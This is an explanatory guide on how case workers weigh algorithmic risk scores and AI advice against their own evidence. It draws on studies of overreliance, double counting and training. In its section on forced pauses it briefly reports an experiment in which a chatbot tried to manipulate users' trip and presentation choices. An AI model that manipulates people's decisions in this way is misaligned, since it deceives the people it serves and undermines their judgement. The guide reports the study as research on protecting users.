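Few people combine evidence this way. Many seem to take a weighted average of their own estimate and the algorithm's, using the same weights in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting.

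Suppose a model gives two jobseekers each a 60 percent risk of long-term unemployment, and their counsellor thinks the risk is 20 percent for both. The first client has shown her a signed contract for a job that starts in April. She knows only what is on the second client's registration form, which the model also uses. If she always averages her estimate with the model's, she will put both clients at 40 percent. That is too high for the first client, because the contract should make her rely far less on the model. It is probably too low for the second, where she should rely on the model more because she has no information that it lacks.

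Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this habit in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants leaned towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25 percent, even though they could not see how it combined those inputs.

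This is a better result than Holstein and colleagues got with house prices, where messages about missing facts made no clear difference to accuracy. Neither team studied case workers, so an agency can't count on a gain of 25 percent. But the result is another reason to give staff the list of inputs, because without that list the counsellor can't tell which kind of jobseeker she is dealing with.

An agency can use its own records to check whether staff give a score the same weight regardless of what else they know, provided they write down an estimate before and after seeing the score. It can then compare cases where staff had evidence the algorithm lacked with cases where they had none. If staff move their estimates about as far towards the score in both, they are probably not considering what information the score leaves out.

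### Counting the same facts twice

The other common mistake is to treat a score as independent of facts that went into it. Suppose 5 percent of reported children are later removed from home, and three earlier reports about one child's family have raised the model's estimate for that child to 20 percent. The reports have multiplied the odds by 4.75, from 1:19 to 1:4. If a team member then cites the reports as further evidence and the team multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, it will count the reports twice and arrive at a risk of 54 percent.

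Double counting can also make a family look too safe. A clean record already lowers the score, so a case worker who then treats the absence of past concerns as further evidence of safety is counting the same record twice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when counting shared information twice makes advice harmful. In their model, the benefit of seeing a prediction is the value of the new information it gives the person, minus the loss from using it badly. If the person and the system share little information, the advice helps even someone who ignores the overlap. If they share a moderate amount, a weak system makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one makes up for the double counting. If they share a great deal, either the person alone or the system alone does better than the person with the system's help.

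Buying a more capable system doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if a system improves by drawing more facts from the same pool, the expected share that the person already knows stays about the same. A new model that uses more of the county's old records may be more accurate and still overlap just as much with what a team that reads those records already knows.

The best evidence that professionals double count comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays of real patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an algorithm's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured the radiologists' accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The algorithm was more accurate than 78 percent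 of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm did not use, reduced their error by 4 percent.

The average combined gains and losses. Predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. Extra information can't on average hurt someone who combines it correctly with what they already know, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes that would produce this pattern. They had estimates from 68 of the radiologists for the same patients with and without the algorithm. In the model that best fit these estimates, the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where correct use would give both a weight of 1. They also treated the algorithm's prediction as independent of what they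 had seen in the X-ray.

Ignoring the overlap between the algorithm's evidence and one's own can push an estimate in the wrong direction. A radiologist might see a worrying shadow and put the chance of disease at 60 percent, while an algorithm with the same image gives 30 percent. If only 15 percent of patients have the disease, someone who treats the 30 percent as a separate opinion will take it as further evidence of disease and go above 60. But an algorithm would usually give a shadow like that a higher number, so 30 percent is a reason to go below 60. The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap pushed in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments, and that in those the radiologists did worse with the algorithm than without it. A middling risk score could mislead a team in the same way if the team has just read out an alarming history.

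The radiologists knew that the algorithm used only the X-ray. Before starting, they had read about how it worked, looked at 50 examples and answered comprehension questions. A lecture on overlap therefore probably won't be enough. Practice might do more, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test any training. They concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the algorithm alone. Douglas County similarly keeps the score from its investigators.

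### Why more trust can make things worse

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) extended the model by Amin and colleagues to include people who give a system too little weight. They found that this underweighting can partly protect people from double counting, which is a reason to be careful about responding to a weight of 0.26 by teaching people to trust the algorithm more.

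A case worker who completely ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the system's can become less accurate when the system becomes more capable. If they give the system its full weight, this can happen once they hold more than half of its evidence. If they give it only about a quarter of its full weight, it can happen only when they hold more than about 86 percent. A course that raised trust in the system without teaching staff to spot shared facts could therefore make their decisions worse, so it seems safer to teach overlap first.

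Kong and colleagues estimated the weight from data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, both now old. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points with help, but people gave the models only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Giving the models the right weight would have added about 2.6 points with the stronger model and almost nothing with the weaker one. The models' evidence overlapped little with the people's, so the data provide little information about how badly people double count shared evidence.

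People also undervalue evidence from other people. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), participants gave a partner's information 41 percent less weight than their own, even when they sat next to the partner and watched them collect it by drawing balls from an urn. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) again found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight. However, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement in various estimation and forecasting tasks.

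### Asking how far the score should move

Changing the question that staff answer could help with both mistakes. Agencies tend to ask, in effect, "What do you think the risk is?" *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking instead how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that the staff member has and the algorithm does not use. The paper calls the answer a private information adjustment.

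The reason it works is fairly simple. Suppose the correct forecast is $P + V$, where $P$ comes from information that both the algorithm and the person have, and $V$ comes from the person's private evidence. People are inconsistent, so they make a random error with each part. A fresh forecast contains both errors:

$$\text{fresh forecast} = (P + \varepsilon_P) + (V + \varepsilon_V)$$

If the algorithm supplies $P$ and the person supplies only the adjustment, the first error disappears:

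$$\text{algorithm plus adjustment} = P + (V + \varepsilon_V)$$

The advantage is largest when people handle the shared information erratically, as they may after reading a 200-page file at the end of the day. It shrinks when they are erratic about their private evidence, and a perfectly consistent person would gain nothing. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. In that paper, a statistical method made the final forecast, using people's answers as an input. Agencies don't decide cases this way. But Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a similar idea with people who made the final prediction themselves. Participants' error fell by 34 percent when the researchers steered them towards using only their private information to depart from the algorithm.

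A case worker could answer two questions: "What do you know that the score doesn't use?" and "How much should that raise or lower the risk?" For her first jobseeker, the counsellor would write "signed contract, starts in April" and lower the risk estimate a lot. For the second, she would have nothing to write, so she would keep the estimate of 60 percent. The team that mentioned three earlier reports would find them on the list of the score's inputs and cross them out.

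The method assumes that the algorithm handles its own information well. If the software failed to link the stepfather's records, the team should have someone correct the data and rerun the score, since guessing at an adjustment would be less accurate. Starting from the score could also keep staff's estimates too close to it, as happened to the game show viewers who saw the algorithm's flag first. Staff should therefore write down what they have seen and heard before they open the score, then decide how far that evidence should move the risk estimate.

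### Meehl and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl would have let case workers adjust predictions only very rarely. His *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of predicting things like whether a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would recover. Either an expert studied the case and formed a judgement, or a clerk put a few recorded facts into a formula. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies he found, the formula did at least as well as the expert. One likely reason is that a formula always gives a fact the same weight, whereas an expert's weighting changes with mood, fatigue and whatever stands out in the file.

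Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* reports that people usually make more accurate judgments when they see a statistical method's result, but are still less accurate than the method alone. It concludes that the most accurate course is often to leave the person out. The researchers behind one experiment it describes suggested that people paid more attention to an algorithm's seemingly stupid mistakes than to their own more frequent ones.

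Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the professor's doctor says that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula. The broken leg is easy to verify, and it almost settles the question whatever the professor's age or habits. It is also too rare for a formula based on past cases to account for it. If its likelihood ratio is 1 to 1,000, the chance of a cinema visit falls from 90 percent to just under 1 percent.

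Case workers also encounter "broken legs", facts that justify overriding a prediction. For example, the violent father whose record raised the score may have died last month, or a jobseeker may have signed an employment contract. "The mother seems motivated this time" doesn't qualify, because a colleague can't verify it and many motivated parents relapse. The boy's disclosure doesn't qualify either, because it raised his risk to 30 percent and left the outcome uncertain.

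Meehl worried that people allowed to override a formula for "broken legs", rare and decisive facts that the formula leaves out, would see them too often. The bail judges whose overrides were mostly no better than random presumably thought they had good reasons. A supervisor could ask staff to mark the overrides they consider broken legs, then count the marks after six months. If a quarter of all cases are marked, most of the marks probably reflect ordinary evidence.

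However, Meehl's argument is strongest when the expert and the formula have the same information and try to predict the same thing. Douglas County's screening teams have different information from the score and are trying to predict something different. In Grimon and Mills's trial, obeying the score would have done no better than letting teams use their judgement alongside it. A rule that allowed departures only for broken legs would make teams ignore moderately strong evidence that the score doesn't contain, such as the disclosure. That is too strict for most child protection work, though it might suit a service whose staff have little evidence beyond what the score includes.

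### When nobody knows the ratio

Case workers can't look up a reliable likelihood ratio for most of what they see and hear. An asylum office seldom learns whether it was right to disbelieve someone. A child protection agency sees what happened to the children, but its own decisions affected those outcomes, and its files mention some facts only when a case worker thought them worth writing down.

Employment services are better placed because they can often find out who got a job. Rambjer's figures from Sweden allow a rough calculation. About 56 percent of all jobseekers found full-time work within six months. Among those whose case worker had recorded that they already had some work or would start a job soon, about 80 percent did, so their odds were about 3 times as high. Where the case worker had recorded only a belief that the person would find work, the figure was about 63 percent, and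 the odds were about 1.3 times those of all jobseekers. The algorithm had recommended extra help for both groups, so comparing them with people it had rated similarly would probably give higher ratios. Still, a record of current work or an upcoming job seems to have been much stronger evidence than a case worker's expectation.

To estimate a ratio, an agency should compare cases with similar scores. Any difference then reflects what the fact adds to the score, so the agency doesn't have to guess how much of the fact the score already reflects. The estimate will be imprecise. Suppose staff read the files of 40 children whom the authorities later removed and 200 whom they did not, all with similar scores, and find a specific disclosure in 16 of the first group and 10 of the second. The ratio is 8 (40 percent against 5 percent), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16.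 For a child whose risk was 5 percent before the disclosure, that interval implies a new risk between 17 and 46 percent.

Rough categories must suffice for everything else. The bands below are suggestions, but the percentages are calculated. For reassuring evidence, the ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among children who stay at home.

| Strength of the evidence | Rough ratio | A worrying fact raises 5% to | A reassuring fact lowers 35% to |
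|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, because the score uses it or it is just as common either way | 1 | 5% | 35% |
| Weak | Up to 2 | At most 10% | No lower than 21% |
| Moderate | 2 to 5 | 10–21% | 10–21% |
| Strong | 5 to 10 | 21–34% | 5–10% |
| Close to a broken leg | Over 10 | More than 34% | Less than 5% |

To choose a row, a case worker can picture 100 children with this score whom the authorities will remove and 100 whom they won't, and estimate how many in each group would show what the worker has observed. These numbers are guesses, but a colleague can make their own separately, and a large difference gives the two something specific to discuss. Several weak facts can add up to a moderate one, but only if they are independent. "Withdrawn", "quiet" and "doesn't join in" may all describe the same observation.

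Agencies also need to agree on what words like "likely" mean. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues used a scale with six labels, from "highly unlikely" for below 10 percent to "highly likely" for 90 percent and above. Child protection would need a different scale, because this one labels a 35 percent risk "unlikely", and 35 percent is the risk that Douglas County's highest score represents.

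Sometimes the starting risk is missing too, as when a language model gives an opinion without a percentage. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied how a person can safely use advice of unknown quality. If the system tends to err where the person doesn't, and its answers have at least some connection with the truth, giving them a little weight is sure to improve the person's judgments on average. If the two tend to make the same errors, a sure improvement requires a better system or a less accurate person.

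Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to make the same errors on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on what others might miss reduced this overlap but didn't reliably remove it. A chatbot's agreement should therefore reassure a benefits officer less than an independent check would, and she should look up the rule if the answer matters.

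## The steps of a query

Before weighing a prediction against private evidence, a case worker has to know that the prediction is about the right family and that the evidence is sound. The procedure below puts those checks in order. Experiments support some steps, and others are common sense. The times are rough estimates for planning.

| Step | What the case worker does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes which way they lean, and why | 2 |
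| 2 | Reads the prediction and what it stands for | 1 |
| 3 | States the conflict in one sentence | 1 |
| 4 | Checks identities, dates and records | 5 |
| 5 | Compares the prediction target with the question to be decided | 1 |
| 6 | Tests their own evidence | 5 |
| 7 | Gets one more fact or a colleague's view | 10 |
| 8 | Follows, overrides or refers | 3 |
| 9 | Records the reason | 3 |
| 10 | Reports any suspected fault | 2 |

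A query takes about half an hour if people answer the phone. An office that gets 2,000 reports a year and queries one in ten would need roughly 100 hours a year for this. A case worker can save time by deciding as soon as nothing they might still learn would change the decision.

Two earlier examples show how a query can end. The boy with the burn has a score of 3, but his team leans towards investigating. The girl has a score of 20, but her mother has finished treatment and her grandmother has moved in, so her team leans towards screening out the report.

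### Judging before seeing the score

Once a case worker has seen a score, they can't find out what they would have thought without it. If they write down their own view beforehand, they can compare the score with it.

The order also affects how much the advice sways people. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI-written summaries of user reviews. The summaries had the most influence when people read them before the reviews, especially if they were negative. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion. Judging first therefore protects people from bad advice, but it can also keep good advice from changing their minds.

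People who are sure of their first answer are particularly hard to persuade. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers sometimes differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident in their own, but 36 percent when they were most confident. The link between confidence and switching remained after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right.

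It seems best to write down a leaning and the reasons for it, but not a decision. For the boy, that might be "Leaning towards investigating, because the teacher saw a round burn this morning". This is a compromise between deciding before seeing the score, as in Douglas County, and seeing the score before deliberating, as in Grimon and Mills's trial, though neither study tested this compromise.

This step fails if staff look at the score first and then write a leaning that matches it. Software can prevent this by hiding the score until they save the note. The step also fails if staff paste the same phrase into every case, which a supervisor can spot by reading a few of the notes.

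### Devices that force a pause

Some designers build the pause into the software. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

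When the AI was wrong, people who had faced one of these obstacles picked the right ingredient to remove 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent of those who saw the advice immediately. People with no AI were right 49 percent of the time, so the obstacles prevented only some of the errors caused by wrong advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three obstacles.

Across all the meals, though, the obstacles made almost no difference (57 percent correct against 56). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains that the obstacles also made people follow correct advice less often. An agency that measured only automation bias would have missed this effect and judged the obstacles a success.

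Asking people to make more effort doesn't necessarily protect them better either. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices. A brief warning at the right moment cut the share of manipulative recommendations they followed from 72 to 54 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warning, though with only 30 people in each group they could have missed a small benefit. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which forced pauses failed to correct for biased advice about mental health emergencies.

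*Who Does What* mentions that doctors who get too many alerts stop paying attention to them, so an agency should probably not require a pause on every case. A short prompt that appears for a specific reason, such as "No date of birth for one adult in this household", takes seconds and shows the case worker what to check.

### Reading the prediction and stating the conflict

A case worker should read a prediction as a description of similar cases, not as an instruction. The girl's 20 doesn't mean "investigate".

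In an experiment reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Their choices were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, they sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave similar advice as a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. A case worker who mentally rewords a recommendation may not get the same protection, so the agency should change the wording on the screen if it can.

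The next step is to write one sentence that states the prediction and a fact that conflicts with it. For the boy, it could be "His score is 3, but his teacher saw a round burn on his arm and he told her that his stepfather did it". For the girl, it could be "Her score is 20, but her mother has finished treatment and her grandmother has moved in". If the best anyone can write after "but" is "the mother seems nice", there is no evidence to test, and the team can stop and give the score its usual weight. Writing the sentence takes a minute, but it fails when people give a conclusion instead of a fact, as in "the score is low but I'm worried".

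A larger weakness is that a query triggered by conflict misses cases where the case worker and the system make the same mistake. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage advice more when it matched their own judgement. Clinicians in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* also decided faster when a tool agreed with them.

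In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied cases where an expert and an AI are both wrong. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own earlier mistake. Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study of ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Those cases made up two-thirds of all errors in that study.

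An agency can partly fill this gap by running the query on a random sample, perhaps one in twenty, of the cases in which the case worker and the system agree. These cases have no conflict to describe, so the case worker instead writes down the strongest fact against the shared view.

### Advice that arrives as fluent text

Generated text makes these steps harder because it often contains no number to interpret, and a well-written answer with references looks as if someone has already checked it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers.

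With the AI's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported the AI's answer.

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
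| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

These figures don't prove that citations caused the difference. Every answer came with citations, and the figures compare answers the physicians judged to be supported with the rest. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The bottom row also includes only 48 decisions.

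Checking citations is still worthwhile. The AI was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters judged that the sources supported its answer, and on 66 percent of the others. But the physicians who abandoned right answers had looked at the sources too, so asking whether a source supports the answer isn't enough. A benefits officer should open the cited rule, check that it is in force and applies to this claimant, then look for an exception that would reverse the result.

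Extra detail about how a system reached its answer can persuade people without informing them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and specifications, or both.

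People who saw everything followed right advice more often than people who saw only the verdict (77 percent against 68), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (35 percent against 44). They were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They still made more correct decisions overall (67 percent against 62), because the advice was usually right and they followed it more often.

The separate verdicts had an effect mainly when they agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the AI more. A case worker who sees several green ticks beside a recommendation should ask whether each one reflects a separate check.

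Asking the software to argue the other side has given mixed results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Participants' accuracy rose from 28 to 38 percent, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions, but they did not become significantly better at catching the AI's errors.

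In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question a chatbot about law, medicine and an invented language. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers did better when the chatbot was wrong, but not overall. Getting a counterargument takes a minute or two, so it's reasonable to ask for one, but it can't replace looking up the rule.

### Checking the records and the question

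The case worker checks identities and dates early because this can settle a conflict without anyone having to weigh evidence. The worker confirms that the software has linked every adult in the home and has not included a stranger's history, that the records are recent, and that the score belongs to the right child.

A colleague finds that the software hasn't linked the boy's stepfather because nobody entered the man's date of birth. She enters it, but a new score won't appear until tomorrow. The girl's records are complete, and the 20 is her own score, not her brother's.

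These checks take about five minutes, or much longer if another agency holds the records. They fail when staff look only for errors that would support their own view. The girl's team would like to find a stranger's criminal history in her file, while the boy's team would like to find that one is missing from his. Everyone should therefore look for both false and missing matches.

Next, the case worker compares what the system predicts with the decision they have to make. This takes a minute if they have a one-page list of what the system uses and predicts.

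Staff could use this step as an excuse to dismiss any score, since the target almost never matches the decision exactly. They should have to say why the mismatch matters in this case. It matters for the boy because his score predicts removal, while his team has to respond to a fresh injury. It matters much less for the girl because her team argues that the home has become safer, which should also make removal less likely.

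### Testing one's own evidence

Staff who have just found fault with a score may forget to examine their own evidence as closely. They should ask who saw or heard what was reported, when, and how the information reached them. In the boy's case, a staff member calls the teacher back. She saw the burn herself, and the boy named his stepfather when she asked "What happened to your arm?", a question that did not suggest an answer.

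The case worker then names at least one innocent explanation and asks what else would be true if it were right. For example, the boy might have been hit by a spark from a bonfire, but then he or a classmate would probably have mentioned the bonfire. Staff should not test this by ringing the stepfather, who could put pressure on the boy before anyone has spoken to the boy.

Case workers also need to check whether reassuring evidence has a less reassuring explanation. "Finished treatment" could mean that the girl's mother completed the programme or that she stopped going, and a grandmother who has moved in may be staying for only a fortnight. The clinic confirms that the mother completed the programme, and the grandmother says she has given up her own flat.

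This takes around five minutes plus the calls. It fails when people discard evidence because they can think of an innocent explanation. They can think of one for almost any injury, and a possible explanation only weakens the evidence.

### One more fact, or another person

Looking for more information can make a mistaken person more certain. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The freelancers made their own estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. After the research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

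A checklist, also written by GPT-4, did not help. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were about as accurate as the others, at 73 percent. The main experiment can't show whether judging first is better than judging later, because everyone in it judged first. But judging first did not stop them from interpreting the evidence in GPT-4's favour.

A case worker should look for a single fact that could change the decision and say beforehand what each possible answer would mean. For example, the worker might say, "If the grandmother has moved in before and left, we investigate." Rereading the file to see if anything turns up doesn't count as a test.

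A colleague can help in the same way, ideally by giving a view before hearing the score or anyone else's opinion. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a colleague who confirms a wrong diagnosis can make a doctor more confident in it. Disagreement can mislead too. Mishra and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether or not it was right. When a colleague disagrees, it helps to ask what they noticed, since the answer may be a fact the team can check.

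Getting a second opinion mainly requires ten minutes of a colleague's time. This step fails when the colleague has read only the same file as the case worker, because their opinion adds little.

The boy's team skips this step because they would investigate the burn whatever a colleague said. The girl's team asks a colleague who worked with the family two years ago. The colleague remembers that the grandmother also moved in then and left two months later after an argument.

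### Making the decision

The team can now follow the prediction, override it or refer the case. Referral needs its own option on the form because people tend to forget it once they have advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. When money depended on the answer, the figures were 39 and 7 percent. A case worker who doesn't know should be able to choose "refer" and name the person who will take the case.

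The boy's team overrides the score and investigates. They have a recent injury, a statement from the child and a known gap in the records used to calculate the score.

The girl's team had leaned against investigating, but they follow the score and investigate too. Their good news was true, but by the earlier calculation her risk would still be above the example threshold for investigating. The grandmother's earlier departure also makes the news less reassuring.

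Managers should treat that result as a normal end to a query. Staff who feel that half an hour of checking has to lead to an override will override too often. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. They had only the same photographs and specifications as the AI, and without further evidence, overriding a system that is right three times out of four is usually a mistake.

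### Writing down the reason

A useful reason gives the deciding fact, its source and date, why the prediction doesn't already cover it, and how it affects the decision. The boy's team could write:

> This case needs investigating now, despite its score of 3, because the boy has a fresh injury. On 6 May his teacher saw a round burn on his left arm, and he told her his stepfather did it. The model doesn't use the allegation, and the stepfather's records were not linked.

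A reviewer would learn nothing from "professional judgement" or "score seems too low". A short menu of categories also helps, because with Sweden's reason codes an analyst can separate reasons about forecasts from those about eligibility rules and clients' wishes. The menu can't replace the written sentences, since staff in a hurry will pick whichever category comes first.

The girl's team needs to write a reason as well:

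> We should investigate this referral, in line with its score of 20. The clinic confirmed that the mother completed treatment in March. The grandmother has moved in, but she left after two months last time. This is not enough to screen the referral out.

If only overrides required an explanation, following the system would always be less work, and tired staff would drift towards it.

Three minutes should be enough for either note. People can write a fluent justification for a decision they made for other reasons, and the required replies in *AI Watchdog* had no detectable benefit. The notes will therefore probably help later reviewers of the case more than the people who write them.

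### Reporting a suspected fault

Whatever broke the link to the stepfather may affect other families, as Allegheny County's database fault did, so someone should report it even though the team has already made its decision. A good report takes two minutes to write and gives the case, the score on the screen, the date and what looks wrong. It goes to a named person who replies, because staff will stop sending reports if nobody ever answers.

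Staff should report faults such as wrong records, impossible dates, scores that change for no apparent reason, and summaries that contain things nobody said. A bad outcome after a low-risk prediction is not necessarily a fault, since some low-risk cases still end badly.

### When there is no time for a full query

A case worker must not run a full query when someone could come to serious harm before it is finished. If the teacher had phoned at two o'clock to say that the stepfather would collect the boy at three, half an hour of checks would have used up most of the time available to protect him.

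In that situation, the case worker should confirm the child's identity and location, call a supervisor and follow the agency's emergency procedure. The score forecasts removal within two years, so it is very weak evidence of whether the child is in danger this afternoon. A low score is therefore no reason to delay, and a score of 20 alone does not make the case an emergency.

The agency should set this rule in advance, because people under pressure rely on whatever is in front of them. Rosbach and colleagues timed experts on half of the images and found that the experts relied more on the AI when timed, although they were less drawn to estimates that matched their own earlier mistakes.

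Where the law allows a choice, the best emergency step is one that protects the person and is easy to undo. Someone can meet the boy at school and speak to him before he goes home. Taking him into care is much harder to undo, even if he returns the next day, so it needs its own legal grounds whatever the algorithm's score is. A benefits officer whose client has no money for food can make an emergency payment and check the system's refusal on Monday.

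The case worker then notes the time and the steps they skipped, and completes those steps on the next working day. A supervisor should count these cases, because if a third of an office's queries are labelled urgent, staff probably don't have enough time for ordinary ones.

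## Designing the course: content, practice and feedback

A case worker can know every step of querying a score and still follow a wrong one or reject a right one. A trainer therefore has to plan the course around what trainees should be able to do with a case. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) recommend backward design, a method from teaching in which the designer first names the abilities trainees should end up with, then decides how to observe them, and only then chooses lessons and exercises. They want staff to take part from the start, because staff can say what they would do differently if the course had worked.

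### What trainees should be able to do

A child protection agency might start with this list:

- say what the score predicts, over what period and from which records
- find the facts in a file that the model doesn't have
- judge how strong those facts are and whether the score already reflects them
- spot missing or mismatched records
- leave a sound prediction alone
- write down a reason that a colleague could check

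Trainers easily forget about leaving sound predictions alone, because nothing visible happens when someone does it well.

Even experienced staff may first need to learn what the score means. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a simulated session in which three teams, with 19 child welfare staff in all, each screened seven to nine cases using a score from 1 to 20. They discussed each case for five to ten minutes, as they normally would. Some staff were unsure how to use a score that doesn't recommend a decision, and one team felt it knew too little about the score's meaning to use it accurately. The staff didn't need help understanding the consequences of screening a report in or out, because they already had extensive training on this. A course for working staff can probably omit this subject and spend the time on the scoring system.

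### Lessons and warnings

Explanation is the cheapest way to teach, and the law now encourages general lessons in AI literacy, but few researchers have tested whether such lessons improve decisions. A review of 53 articles about AI in social work, listed in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), called for specific training in evaluating what AI contributes. In medicine, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot. It notes that studies of automation bias at this stage of training are still scarce.

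A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives some idea of how much such lessons can achieve. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians.

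Physicians who got error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose advice included errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 20. These scores include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, wrong advice lowered scores on the other cases by an average of about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted it.

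Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm. But a great deal of harm remained after 20 hours of teaching, which is more than most agencies will offer. An agency that gives its staff a half-day lecture on AI shouldn't assume they can now catch wrong predictions.

Trained staff may still do better with such systems than without them. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training completed a similar set of cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so they probably rejected some sound advice or never asked for it. The paper presents its result as a reason to teach physicians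 about AI, but both groups had the same training, so the result is better evidence for giving trained physicians access to the model.

Changing what people see on the screen may achieve more than another lesson. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, they saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the signals helped. Still, the result is a good reason for a trainer to ask the system's supplier for signals about individual cases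 before booking more classroom time.

If a trainer does warn staff about errors, the wording matters. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had people decide whether tissue samples showed a made-up disease by looking at which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI with a consistent bias advised them on 60 samples, and then they classified 25 alone. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias than those told that it was right 80 percent of the time.

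In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also reduced the bias people picked up. But in a third, people with AI advice still made more errors than people who worked without it. The task was easy enough to do well unaided, so participants lost little by doubting the AI. A case worker who doubts a score, however, may lose information about the family that she can't easily get elsewhere.

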